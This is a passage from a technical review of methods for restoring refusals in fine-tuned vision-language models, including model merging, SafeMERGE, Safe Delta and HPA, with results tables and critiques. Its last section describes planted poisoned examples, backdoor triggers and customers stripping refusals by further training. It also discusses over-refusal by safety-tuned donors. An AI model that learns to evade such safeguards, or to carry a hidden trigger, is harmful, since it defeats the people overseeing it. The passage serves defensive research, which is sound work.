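Lee and colleagues tested this kind of merge on two fine-tuned versions of the VLM they had built from Llama 2 Chat 7B. The safe one was their sequential VLGuard model, which refused too much and had lost much of its visual score. They trained the other on WildVision-Chat-46k, a set of conversations about images, and it was good at visual tasks but unsafe.

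They tried a range of donor shares. A larger share lowered ASR but also lowered visual accuracy. To choose among them, they used

score = ½ · (100 − average of text ASR and image ASR) + ½ · visual accuracy

The linear merge scored best at a donor share of 0.4. Lee and colleagues then compared it with two methods designed to reduce interference between updates.

TIES keeps only the largest changes in each update. Where the remaining changes to a weight have opposite signs, it picks the sign with the larger total magnitude and averages only the changes with that sign. Suppose one model raised a weight by 0.3 and the other lowered it by 0.5. An equal linear merge lowers the weight by 0.1, while TIES lowers it by 0.5 if both changes remain after the first step. DARE drops a random fraction p of the changes and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the expected update the same.

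The table gives the results in percent, with scores recomputed from the other columns. Tulu-2-VL is a VLM built from another Llama 2 descendant.

| Model | ASR, text | ASR, images | Visual average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM before either extra training | 54.4 | 96.2 | 64.5 | 44.6 |
| Linear merge, 40% donor | 0.3 | 0.7 | 61.6 | 80.5 |
| TIES | 0.4 | 1.8 | 60.7 | 79.8 |
| DARE | 0.9 | 1.4 | 61.1 | 80.0 |
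| Donor merged with Tulu-2-VL | 1.2 | 1.8 | 61.6 | 80.0 |
| Linear merge merged again with Tulu-2-VL | 1.1 | 1.0 | 63.2 | 81.1 |

The linear merge was about as safe as the donor and recovered 87% of the visual score that VLGuard training had removed. Mixing VLGuard into the visual training would score only 70.3 on the same formula, mainly because it did little for text requests. The three merging methods performed too similarly to rank, so linear merging, which has the fewest settings, is a reasonable default.

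The chat-tuned model may not have contributed much. It and the VLGuard-tuned model started from the same VLM, so the merge equals that VLM plus 40% of the VLGuard update and 60% of the chat update. Shrinking the VLGuard update might have restored most of the visual skill without any chat training. Merging the VLGuard-tuned model with the original VLM at the same ratio would test this.

The result was weaker when Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Vicuna as the backbone. ASR was again about 1% on both text and images, but the visual average was only 49.4, compared with 61.9 for the chat-tuned model and 39.9 for the donor. They call this balanced, but a customer would probably not accept a loss of 12.5 points. Over-refusal improved far more, with the merged model refusing 31.1% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 92.8% for the donor and 24.7% for the chat-tuned model.

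The way the ratio was chosen also makes the Llama 2 result look somewhat better than it should. The score used to choose it came from the same benchmarks as the reported results, so the ratio may partly fit chance variation in them. The score also does not measure over-refusal. A model that refused every request would score 50, with 0% ASR and 0% visual accuracy, which is higher than the original VLM's 44.6.

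Choosing the merging ratio on held-out data would require safety prompts, harmless requests and visual questions that are not used for the reported results. All versions of a question, including its three images in MM-SafetyBench, would have to stay on the same side of the split. TIES and DARE would also need the same amount of tuning as the linear merge.

### Merging only the layers that drifted

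SafeMERGE, Djuhera and colleagues' own method, leaves most of the task update alone. It uses SafeLoRA's test to find layers whose updates point away from the alignment direction, then merges those layers with a safety donor:

1. Fine-tune a LoRA copy of the aligned model on a small set of harmful requests with safe answers. Djuhera and colleagues tried 100 to 2,500 examples and kept the least harmful model.
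2. Run SafeLoRA's test on each layer, using its faster projection matrix C.
3. Where a layer's cosine similarity is below the threshold τ, replace its task update ΔW with αΔW + (1 − α)ΔW_safe. Otherwise keep ΔW.

A layer that fails the test still keeps much of its task update. *SafeCOMM* (2025) applied the method to telecom models and searched α values from 0.7 to 0.9. In Djuhera and colleagues' experiments, the best τ was usually between 0.6 and 0.8, and the merge changed 28 to 34 LoRA layers.

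These are their results after mathematics training. Each cell gives accuracy and then the share of harmful answers on DirectHarm, both in percent.

| Model | Starting | Tuned | Merged with starting model | SafeLoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.7 / 5.0 | 27.4 / 27.8 | 25.9 / 9.5 | 26.2 / 10.2 | 27.0 / 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 / 11.3 | 78.2 / 28.3 | 77.1 / 13.5 | 77.9 / 15.1 | 78.5 / 8.8 |
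| Qwen 2 7B | 58.4 / 18.2 | 70.1 / 25.3 | 69.3 / 17.4 | 74.4 / 22.3 | 72.9 / 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.6 / 14.2 | 77.0 / 22.1 | 65.7 / 17.7 | 78.1 / 19.4 | 78.4 / 10.1 |

Three of the four SafeMERGE models were safer than the models they started from. That is hard to achieve by shrinking an update, so the gain probably came from the donor. The choice of layers also matters. Raising τ to merge more layers improved safety but reduced task accuracy, and selecting layers by the size of the change instead of its direction reduced Llama 3.1's accuracy to 42.1%.

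Linear merging was again the most reliable way to combine the selected layers. DARE did about as well, while TIES worked for Llama 2 on mathematics but failed on medical questions and on the other models. The main comparison doesn't measure over-refusal, which merging with a safer model could easily increase.

For a VLM, the trainer would need an unaligned version to compute C, as with SafeLoRA, and a donor trained on both images and text. HPA, from Wang and colleagues, is even more selective and restores only chosen columns of weights from the earlier model.

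### Tests on medical VLMs

The most useful newer evidence comes from Zhao, Mou and colleagues' *The Forgotten Shield* (2026). They tried to repair two medical VLMs, one of which, Lingshu-7B, is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One baseline was Farn and colleagues' method of merging the fine-tuned model with the starting model. Another, RESTA, adds a safety vector. To get this vector, the trainer fine-tunes a copy of the starting model on harmful data and subtracts the copy's weights from the starting model's.

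Zhao and colleagues' own method starts from the same safety vector:

1. Remove the part of the safety vector that is parallel to the medical update, so that adding safety interferes less with medical skill.
2. Scale both vectors to length 1 and add them to the starting model, each with its own coefficient.
3. Search for coefficients that give a good combination of safety and medical accuracy on a validation set.

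The search can use one pair of coefficients for the whole model or a pair for each layer. The table shows attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, converted from the paper's safety scores. VQA-RAD contains questions about radiology images, and the last column is the average score on seven written medical exams. All figures are percentages for Lingshu-7B.

| Version | ASR, text | ASR, FigStep | VQA-RAD accuracy | Written exams, accuracy |
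|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | 52.5 | 76.3 | 67.4 | 60.8 |
| Merged with starting model | 39.0 | 74.3 | 62.5 | 58.6 |
| RESTA | 0.3 | 0.0 | 61.4 | 46.0 |
| Search, one pair of coefficients | 9.5 | 3.3 | 66.3 | 59.8 |
| Search, a pair per layer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 58.1 | 59.4 |

Merging with the starting model restored some refusals on text prompts but barely improved resistance to FigStep. The starting model probably had little resistance to restore, since Lou and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5-VL 7B failed most of FigStep before any further tuning.

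The safety vector worked much better on image attacks, and choosing its strength by search avoided most of RESTA's damage. The paper recommends the layer-by-layer version for high-stakes medical use because it is the safest. For a hospital that uses the model to read scans, the single pair looks better, because the layer-by-layer version lost 9 points on the only image test among the eight medical ones. The comparison also doesn't measure over-refusal separately, so an ASR of 0% could be partly due to the model refusing too much.

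The coefficients strongly affected performance. Three random sets from the start of the search averaged 44.0% on one Chinese medical exam, with a standard deviation of 27 points, compared with 74.6% for the optimized pair.

### Choosing the ratio

A linear merge takes so little computing that the customer can try many ratios. Most of the work is in testing them:

1. Set aside two collections of test data, one for choosing the ratio and one for the final report. Each needs harmful text requests, harmful requests with images, harmless requests that look dangerous, and examples of the customer's task.
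2. Decide the limits before seeing any results: the highest acceptable ASR for text and for images, the highest acceptable over-refusal rate, and the lowest acceptable task accuracy.
3. Merge at donor shares of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The first and last merges should reproduce the two original models' scores. If they don't, there is a mistake in the merging code.
4. Plot ASR against task accuracy and, separately, against over-refusal. Discard any ratio that another one beats on every measure.
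5. Among the ratios within all the limits, take the one with the highest task accuracy, and try a few more ratios near it.
6. Test the chosen merge once on the second collection, alongside the starting model and the tuned model without a merge.

Over-refusal needs its own plot because a donor model trained on VLGuard may refuse most harmless requests. These invented percentages show how a single score can hide over-refusal. The score uses Lee and colleagues' formula, with task accuracy in place of visual accuracy.

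| Donor share | ASR, text | ASR, images | Harmless refused | Task accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 60 | 4 | 88 | 71.5 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 41 | 6 | 87 | 80.3 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 18 | 9 | 86 | 87.3 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 6 | 16 | 84 | 90.0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 31 | 82 | 90.3 |

The share with the best score is 0.5, at which the model refuses nearly a third of harmless requests. If the customer requires both ASRs to be at most 10%, over-refusal at most 20% and accuracy at least 83%, only a share of 0.4 qualifies. If over-refusal must be at most 10%, no share qualifies, and the customer needs a better donor, such as one trained on ordinary examples as well as safety data.

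*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) used a simpler rule of this kind to merge text models with versions trained to resist attacks. It gave the resistant version the largest share, up to 0.5, that kept accuracy on a commonsense test within 0.05 of the original. The resulting shares for three models were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so 0.4 is only a starting guess for another VLM.

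The effect of a given donor share also depends on how long the donor's safety update is relative to the task update. If the safety update is three times as long, a donor share of 0.4 adds a safety change twice as long as the remaining task change (0.4 × 3 against 0.6). Comparing the lengths of the two updates in each layer shows whether the sweep should concentrate on smaller shares.

### Signs of a failed merge

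A merged model can lose the output format that the customer's software expects. *LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in tests of text models, some merges with a mathematics model could no longer give structured answers, and one could not follow instructions at all. The customer should keep separate counts of wrong answers and of outputs that the software can't read, because the remedies differ.

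A merged model that performs worse than both of its parents is also a bad sign. Ma and colleagues merged an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B with a mathematics version. The two scored 81.1% and 79.0% on school mathematics, but simply adding their updates to the shared base model gave 54.6%. Changing the merging ratio may not fix this if the models have diverged too much, so the first thing to check is whether they share a recent ancestor.

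A merged model can keep refusing jailbreaks but lose the ability to judge harm. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two versions of Gemma 3 1B, one trained to refuse jailbreaks and one to classify how harmful a medical request is. The merged models still refused 81–85% of jailbreaks, but their classification accuracy was at most 12.9%. The two weight updates barely conflicted in direction (cosine similarity 0.011), but the refusal update was consistently larger. A VLM fine-tuned to moderate images could fail the same way after merging, refusing to label harmful pictures that it should flag.

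Merging can also reduce a model's visual skill even as its average score rises. When Zhao and colleagues merged the other medical VLM, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, with its starting model, average accuracy on the eight medical tests rose from 54.7% to 57.2%, but accuracy on VQA-RAD fell from 65.2% to 55.7%.

Merging may also restore refusals only for text, as it did for Lingshu-7B. The next step depends on whether the starting model refuses the same image attacks when tested. If it does and the merged model doesn't, merging in a smaller share of the task update may help. If the starting model doesn't refuse them either, the merge needs a donor model that has learned to refuse them. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes this failure as common for risky combinations of image and text.

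## Restoring selected weights, and how the methods compare on six visual tasks

Linear merging shrinks all of fine-tuning's changes by the same factor. A trainer can instead reset selected weights to their earlier values and keep the rest of the update. This should preserve more of the customer's task if refusals depend on a small part of the update and the trainer can find that part. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) sort repair methods for text models by how much of the model each one edits, from all the weights down to single neurons. They note that more targeted edits depend more on locating safety correctly.

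### Safe Delta

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Delta*, had fine-tuning services in mind, where customers upload datasets of very different sizes and kinds. They argue that existing defenses struggle with this variety and often give up too much safety or too much skill. Safe Delta edits the model after fine-tuning:

1. Estimate how much safety the weight changes have cost.
2. Choose which changes to keep, retaining as much task skill as possible while limiting the total loss of safety.
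3. Add a correction, called the safety compensation vector, to offset some of the loss that remains.

Correcting a restored weight can offset the error from a change that was kept. Suppose two inputs to a layer, A and B, are always equal on harmful requests but differ on the customer's images. Fine-tuning raised A's weight by 0.4 and B's by 0.3. The trainer restores A's weight but keeps the change to B's because the task needs it. On harmful requests, the layer's output is still off by 0.3 times the inputs' shared value. Lowering A's weight to 0.3 below its starting value cancels that error. On the customer's images the two inputs differ, so the layer keeps some of what it learned.

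IRR, a method for text models by Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), similarly removes the weight changes it identifies as unsafe and then recalibrates the ones it keeps.

Lu and colleagues report that Safe Delta consistently preserved safety on four datasets without reducing the models' gains from harmless data. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) got weaker results when they tested it in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*. They fine-tuned three text models on 5,000 task examples and 500 harmful ones. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers. SafeInstr simply mixes safety data into the training set.

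| Model and task | No defense | SafeInstr | Safe Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, dialogue summaries | 62 | 46 | 13 |
| OLMoE, database queries | 64 | 41 | 33 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, dialogue summaries | 49 | 11 | 22 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, database queries | 37 | 8 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, dialogue summaries | 70 | 25 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, database queries | 72 | 21 | 72 |

Safe Delta lowered task scores by only about a point, but it was less safe than SafeInstr in four of the six runs and had no effect in one. All three models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token through a few of many subnetworks. Kim and colleagues attribute the weak results to Safe Delta's assumption that every weight is always active. Fine-tuning also changed which subnetworks received harmful requests, and penalizing that change during training kept harmful answers at 17% or below in all six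 runs. These tests used only text, but the problem could affect some VLMs, since Llama 4 uses the same design and accepts images.

### How HPA chooses columns

Harmonious Parameter Adaptation (HPA), which Wang and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026, restores whole columns of a layer's weight matrix. Each column holds all the weights that multiply one input, so restoring it makes the layer respond to that input as it did before the latest fine-tuning.

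HPA scores each column twice, once for safety and once for the task. The scores come from pruning, a family of methods that remove unimportant weights to make a network smaller. For weight i in column j, the score is

(W_new(i, j) − W_old(i, j))² / [H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ

and the column's score is the average over its weights. H is 2XᵀX, where each row of X holds the layer's inputs for one text token or image vector in a small calibration set. H contains the second derivatives of the squared error in the layer's output, so it describes how quickly that error grows as the weights move. The entry [H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ is small when input j is strong and the other inputs don't carry the same signal. A column therefore scores high if fine-tuning changed it a lot and the calibration examples rely on its input.

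The safety score uses 8 harmful image-instruction pairs with the aligned model's own refusals. The task score uses 128 random examples from the customer's data. The rest of the procedure is:

1. Set the share of columns to restore, p. It falls steadily from 15% in the first layer to 5% in the last, because later layers tend to hold more task-specific knowledge.
2. List the top 2p of columns by safety score and the top 2p by task score.
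3. Restore the columns that appear only on the safety list.
4. If that is less than p, restore more from the columns on both lists, starting with the highest values of (safety score − α · task score). The factor α lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and is lower when the safety scores of these columns tend to exceed their task scores.
5. In every other column, keep the new weights but remove the part of the update that is parallel to the old weights.

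In a layer with 4,096 columns and p at 10%, HPA restores about 410 columns, and each list contains about 819. If 300 columns are only on the safety list, HPA restores all 300, plus 110 of the 519 columns on both lists.

### The scores for two columns

Suppose a layer has two columns of two weights each. Both columns are on both lists, and HPA will restore one of them. The numbers are invented.

| | Column A | Column B |
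|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 1, 2 | 2, −1 |
| Change from fine-tuning | +0.4, +0.2 | +0.2, −0.2 |
| Average squared change | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| [H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ on safety examples | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| [H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ on task examples | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Safety score | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Task score | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| Safety score − α · task score, with α = 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.70 |

Column A has the higher safety score, but the task also depends on it heavily. HPA therefore restores column B, which protects nearly as much safety at a much lower cost to the task. (The formula for α gives 0.495 here, which the table rounds.)

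The two scores for a column have the same numerator, the squared change in its weights, so a column that fine-tuning changed a lot tends to score high on both. Wang and colleagues found that the safety and task lists overlap substantially and cite this as the reason for the balancing step. The shared numerator produces part of that overlap automatically, so the overlap is weak evidence that safety and skill depend on the same weights.

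The safety score is also only loosely related to refusal. It estimates how much a layer's output would change on eight harmful examples, including any change in how the layer recognizes objects in the images. For example, a column could score high because it helps process photos of people.

H sums over all input vectors, so 128 task examples would give scores roughly 16 times as high as 8 safety examples would, even for a column equally important to both. Dividing each H by its number of vectors removes this imbalance. Eight examples may also be too few for H to have an inverse, which requires at least as many vectors as the layer has inputs. LLaVA-1.5 turns each image into 576 vectors, so eight images give about 4,600, while some backbone layers have 11,008 inputs. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal of H, but the constant chosen affects the scores.

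### The last step only rescales a layer

To find the parallel part of the update, HPA treats each weight matrix as one list of numbers. In the example, the old weights are (1, 2, 2, −1) and the update is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, −0.2). Their dot product is 1.4 and the squared length of the old weights is 10, so the parallel part is 0.14 times the old weights, or (0.14, 0.28, 0.28, −0.14). Subtracting this part changes column A's update from (0.4, 0.2) to (0.26, −0.08). Column A's final weights are therefore (1.26, 1.92), and column B keeps its old weights, (2, −1).

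Adding 0.14 times a layer's old weights to those weights would make the whole layer 14% stronger. The last step only undoes this kind of uniform strengthening or weakening. Wang and colleagues intend it to protect what the model learned from earlier tasks, but it removes changes along only one of the millions of directions in each layer, and earlier skills and refusals could depend on any of the others.

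The effect may also be tiny. A random update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.0002 with the old weights, so removing the part parallel to them would change almost nothing. Real updates may be less random, which a trainer can check by computing each layer's cosine similarity.

Subtracting a multiple of the old weights can also make the model harder to store. Many providers keep each customer's LoRA update as a small separate file, and the update this subtraction produces generally can't be represented exactly in that format. Restoring a column, by contrast, only requires setting the same column of LoRA's A matrix to zero.

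### Six tasks on clean data

Wang and colleagues compared HPA with seven other approaches on the safety-aligned LLaVA-1.5-7B that lost about two fifths of its refusals after fine-tuning on six harmless tasks. In order, the tasks were questions about driving scenes, ImageNet photo classification, Flickr30k captions, questions about stock charts, ScienceQA, and TextVQA, which asks about text in photos. Each had 10,000 training examples, except ScienceQA, which had 12,726. The model learned each task with LoRA, and HPA edited the weights after each one.

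Besides Safe Delta, the comparison included SPPFT, which freezes a band of middle layers; elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to important weights; and replay, which mixes stored examples into later training. It also included two methods that aim to reduce forgetting in VLMs but don't target safety. SEFE varies the style of the training answers and limits changes to selected weights, and Model Tailor edits the weights after training.

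These are the task scores after the sixth task. The last column leaves out Flickr30k, for reasons explained below.

| Method | Driving | ImageNet | Flickr30k | Stock charts | ScienceQA | TextVQA | Average | Average without Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model, before tuning | 19.0 | 20.6 | 6.6 | 0.0 | 24.5 | 0.0 | 11.8 | 12.8 |
| Separate model for each task | 49.6 | 94.0 | 152.6 | 86.6 | 83.4 | 56.6 | 87.1 | 74.0 |
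| No defense | 19.3 | 45.2 | 106.6 | 85.2 | 81.1 | 56.6 | 65.7 | 57.5 |
| EWC | 19.5 | 46.1 | 106.5 | 84.8 | 81.7 | 56.5 | 65.9 | 57.7 |
| Replay | 21.3 | 25.6 | 142.0 | 85.3 | 81.4 | 59.9 | 69.3 | 54.7 |
| SEFE | 17.9 | 41.0 | 127.3 | 79.7 | 78.9 | 54.2 | 66.5 | 54.3 |
| Model Tailor | 20.3 | 35.9 | 145.8 | 79.0 | 78.9 | 52.8 | 68.8 | 53.4 |
| SPPFT | 16.3 | 43.9 | 110.3 | 78.2 | 64.0 | 53.7 | 61.1 | 51.2 |
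| Safe Delta | 33.7 | 46.4 | 142.1 | 83.8 | 80.4 | 53.7 | 73.3 | 59.6 |
| HPA | 35.0 | 60.5 | 144.8 | 82.7 | 79.0 | 52.4 | 75.7 | 61.9 |

HPA's average score is 10 points higher than the undefended model's, but only the three earliest tasks improved. On the three latest, HPA scored 2 to 4 points lower. The undefended model forgot nearly everything it had learned about driving scenes, while the model trained with HPA kept about half of that gain. Resetting part of each update preserves more of the earlier training, but it also removes some of what the model has just learned.

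A customer with a single task has no earlier tasks to protect, so the TextVQA column best shows how much HPA would reduce performance. The undefended model scored 56.6. The HPA model scored 52.4, losing about 7% of the undefended model's gain over the aligned model, and the Safe Delta model scored 53.7, losing about 5%. With 5,000 test questions, both losses are probably too large to be due to chance, but the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

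Flickr30k also distorts the average. Its scores are not percentages and can exceed 100, so a change in caption quality affects the average more than a similar change on another task. Flickr30k accounts for nearly two thirds of HPA's lead over the undefended model. Without it, that lead shrinks from 10 points to 4.4, and Replay, SEFE and Model Tailor go from slightly better than no defense to 3 to 4 points worse.

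### Safety on clean data and with 0.1% harmful data

Wang and colleagues repeated the whole sequence after making 0.1% of each dataset harmful, which is about 10 examples per task and 63 in total. The safety tests were the two harmful parts of VLGuard's test set and 487 prompts from Ch3EF, an image-based benchmark of human values. Each cell gives the result for clean data first, then for data with harmful examples. All columns except the last are ASRs in percent.

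| Method | VLGuard, harmful request with harmless image | VLGuard, harmful image | Ch3EF | Average ASR | Average task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 76.9 → 81.5 | 25.3 → 45.7 | 25.5 → 47.4 | 42.6 → 58.2 | 65.7 → 66.7 |
| EWC | 76.7 → 83.2 | 24.9 → 48.0 | 25.5 → 47.2 | 42.4 → 59.4 | 65.9 → 64.9 |
| Replay | 60.4 → 77.2 | 12.9 → 42.3 | 19.9 → 46.8 | 31.1 → 55.5 | 69.3 → 72.9 |
| SEFE | 79.8 → 82.6 | 22.2 → 27.6 | 25.5 → 30.2 | 42.5 → 46.8 | 66.5 → 66.2 |
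| Model Tailor | 60.2 → 67.2 | 7.9 → 15.2 | 16.7 → 39.2 | 28.3 → 40.5 | 68.8 → 70.9 |
| SPPFT | 78.0 → 93.9 | 48.0 → 80.1 | 13.1 → 17.9 | 46.4 → 64.0 | 61.1 → 59.3 |
| Safe Delta | 1.3 → 50.9 | 4.6 → 5.7 | 9.2 → 16.2 | 5.0 → 24.3 | 73.3 → 73.2 |
| HPA | 0.7 → 1.4 | 4.3 → 5.7 | 9.2 → 14.6 | 4.8 → 7.2 | 75.7 → 76.6 |

On clean data, only Safe Delta and HPA came close to the aligned model's average ASR of 2.9%. The two methods were about equally safe, differing by roughly 4 successful attacks out of 1,487 prompts.

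The harmful examples separated the two methods almost entirely on harmful requests with harmless images, where Safe Delta's ASR rose from 1.3% to 50.9% and HPA's rose only to 1.4%. The methods tied on VLGuard's harmful images and differed by about 8 prompts on Ch3EF. Safe Delta was designed for text models, and Wang and colleagues don't explain how they adapted it or whether its safety examples included images, so it is unclear whether Safe Delta itself or their version of it failed.

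The most surprising result is that SPPFT left average ASR higher than with no defense. It halved the ASR on Ch3EF but nearly doubled it on VLGuard's harmful images. Unlike Lee and colleagues' Llama 2 VLM, this starting model did refuse harmful requests with images, so freezing had more to preserve. The band of frozen layers was chosen by a search on text, which may have missed the layers where the model had learned refusals from VLGuard training. SPPFT also had the lowest average task score of any method, so there is little reason to choose it for a VLM like this one.

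EWC's ASR was within 0.2 points of the undefended model's on clean data. Wang and colleagues class EWC and replay as general continual learning methods, but don't state whether EWC measured a weight's importance for refusals or for earlier tasks, or whether replay stored any safety examples. If both methods dealt only with the visual tasks, these results don't show how well they could protect refusals. The text-model results suggest that replay could do much better if it stored safety examples.

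The comparison also leaves out the simplest defense, mixing safety data into the training set. HPA has access to eight refusals that the aligned model wrote. A customer could instead have the model write a few hundred refusals and train on them along with the task data.

### Which parts of HPA matter

Wang and colleagues tested parts of HPA separately on the data with harmful examples. "Forgetting" is the average drop in a task's score from when the model learned the task to the end of the sequence.

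| Version | Average task score | Forgetting | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 66.7 | 24.3 | 58.2 |
| Restore the columns with the highest safety scores | 73.5 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Restore only columns on both lists, by balanced score | 74.2 | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| Restore from both groups | 74.8 | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| Remove the parallel part as well (full HPA) | 76.6 | 3.9 | 7.2 |

The simplest version, which ranks columns by safety score alone, was the safest. Adding the balancing step raised the average task score by about a point and ASR by nearly 4 points. Removing the parallel part then seemed to improve both, raising the task score and lowering ASR, which is odd because this step only rescales layers. The improvement may be due to chance, since Wang and colleagues report a single run of each version.

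Single runs on this sequence can vary a lot. Replay's ImageNet score was 25.6 on clean data and 59.3 on the data with harmful examples. Ten harmful examples are very unlikely to have taught the model to classify photos, so the difference is probably due to variation between runs. Differences of a few points between versions of HPA, or between HPA and Safe Delta on task scores, could have the same cause.

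HPA's effect on safety is more certain, because its ASR stayed low in several further runs. With 8 safety examples, ASR was 7.2%. When Wang and colleagues used 16, 64 or 128, it was between 5.9% and 6.1%, and the average task score fell from 76.6 to about 75. They attribute the lower ASR to better estimates of which columns matter. If their code doesn't correct for the size of the calibration sets, another possible reason is that more safety examples raised the safety scores relative to the task scores.

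They also varied the share of restored columns. Restoring more columns made the model safer but worse at the tasks, and they concluded that robust safety requires restoring at least 10%. Decreasing the share from layer to layer gave a better balance than keeping it fixed.

Changing the order of the tasks left ASR low but altered the effect on task scores. The undefended ASRs suggest that these runs used the data with harmful examples, although Wang and colleagues don't say so.

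| Last task in the sequence | Task score, no defense | Task score, HPA | ASR, no defense | ASR, HPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (the main test) | 66.7 | 76.6 | 58.2 | 7.2 |
| Stock charts | 85.2 | 79.5 | 62.5 | 7.4 |
| ScienceQA | 74.9 | 77.2 | 61.9 | 5.5 |

For the new order ending with stock charts, Wang and colleagues report a task score for HPA nearly 6 points below the undefended model's. This contradicts their statement that HPA outperformed the other methods on every measure in both new orders. The undefended model forgot much less when stock charts came last, so there was less forgetting for HPA to prevent. HPA's benefit to task scores therefore depends on how badly the tasks interfere with one another.

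### How far the results carry over

All these experiments used one VLM from 2023. Wang and colleagues chose a version without ordinary visual instruction training so that it would not have seen the test tasks. Before fine-tuning, it scored close to zero on TextVQA and stock charts. A customer's VLM can already answer such questions, so fine-tuning would probably change its weights less, and restoring some of them could reduce its task skill less.

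The safety tests also favor methods that preserve what the model learned from VLGuard. Wang and colleagues aligned the model with VLGuard and SPA-VL, and two of the three tests come from VLGuard. HPA did less well on Ch3EF, the more independent test. The aligned model's ASR on Ch3EF was 6.4%. With HPA, it rose to 9.2% after the six clean tasks and more than doubled to 14.6% with harmful examples, an increase that HPA's average of 7.2% doesn't show.

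None of the safety tests measured over-refusal. Wang and colleagues used only the harmful requests in VLGuard's test set, which also contains harmless ones. VLGuard training often causes over-refusal, and restoring the columns that matter most for VLGuard-style refusals could preserve it.

The ASRs may also exaggerate how dangerous the other models were. One test question asked how someone could exploit weaknesses in a person's daily routine. The undefended model replied that the person's quickest escape route was to run out of the house, and the Safe Delta model gave a similar reply after the last task. Wang and colleagues present both replies as safety failures. Neither model refused, but the replies would hardly help anyone cause harm.

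Seth and colleagues note that researchers typically test a repair method on their own damaged model, with their own implementations, judge and baselines. Most of this applies to the HPA comparison, but it is still the most complete comparison of such defenses on a VLM. These weaknesses can't easily explain the gap between 58% and 7%, but the ranking of HPA and Safe Delta is much less certain.

### Trying it on a current VLM

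Restoring columns requires the weights from before fine-tuning, a few harmful image requests that the starting model refuses, and some of the customer's training examples. The trainer should start with the version that ranks columns by safety score alone, because it was the safest in the ablation and works with a small LoRA file. Sixteen safety examples seem better than eight, and the set should cover harmful text, harmful images and requests written inside an image.

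The trainer can then restore 5%, 10% and 15% of the columns and compare the results on the customer's task, image attacks and harmless requests that look dangerous. This takes little computing, because fine-tuning only has to run once.

Wang and colleagues don't report a necessary control, which is restoring the same number of random columns. Resetting a random 10% of columns removes about 10% of the update's squared length, and that alone might restore some refusals. A better control would reset columns that changed as much as the ones HPA selects, since HPA tends to score columns with large changes higher. If that worked as well as HPA, the safety examples would have contributed nothing, and the trainer could reset the columns that changed most.

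## When the customer's image-text data is deliberately harmful

Most of the experiments so far used harmless training data. Harmful fine-tuning uses examples that answer harmful requests. Whether a defense still works against them depends on how they got into the dataset and who runs the training.

### How harmful examples get into a dataset

Contamination is accidental when a customer collects images and text from the web or from users and some of the material happens to be harmful, as in LLaVA's training data. The customer is not trying to make the model unsafe and would gladly remove the harmful examples, although retraining LLaVA on cleaned data only partly restored its safety.

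An attacker, such as a data supplier or a crowd worker, might plant a few hundred examples in an otherwise honest dataset of 10,000, choosing them for their effect on the model. The examples may teach the model to answer harmful requests in general, or they may install a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give an output the attacker chose whenever the input contains a certain trigger. A backdoored model can pass all the customer's tests, because those don't contain the trigger.

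A customer who submits a dataset made to remove refusals is the attacker. Most or all of the examples may be harmful, and there may be no legitimate task whose accuracy is worth protecting.

| Case | Who wants the model to change | What a provider can enforce | What a customer with the weights can skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental contamination | Nobody | Screening, added safety data, limits on the update, tests before serving | Everything, at the customer's own risk |
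| Planted minority | A supplier, worker or other outsider | The same, plus a search for poisoned examples | Everything, though this helps the attacker |
| Dataset made to remove refusals | The customer | The same limits and tests, plus rejecting the job or the finished model | Everything, and the customer wants to |

A customer who holds the weights and wants to remove the refusals can skip freezing, projection, merging and weight restoration, or undo them with more training. The customer can also train against any robustness the developer built in before release.

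Attackers don't always need access to the training data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* lists four kinds of access: the training data, the weights, a fine-tuning service, and adapters (small updates such as LoRA files) that people share online. A customer who downloads a poisoned adapter never sees the data used to train it, so they can't screen that data. In the survey's experiments on text models, defenses built for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another.

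### What narrow harmful data did to Gemma 3 4B

Gulati and Raval studied how far the damage from a small harmful dataset can spread in Gemma 3 4B. They built about 1,800 examples, each pairing a photo of a face with a question that invites a racial stereotype about the person and an answer that supplies one. They trained the model on 1,500 of these for a single pass, using LoRA at ranks from 8 to 256.

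The test questions were unrelated to the training topic. One set had 250 ordinary questions about everyday photos, and the other had 150 text-only questions on general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. Gulati and Raval sampled three answers to each question. Another VLM scored each answer for misalignment (harmful, biased or otherwise unsafe behavior) from 0 (none) to 100, and they kept the highest score for each question.

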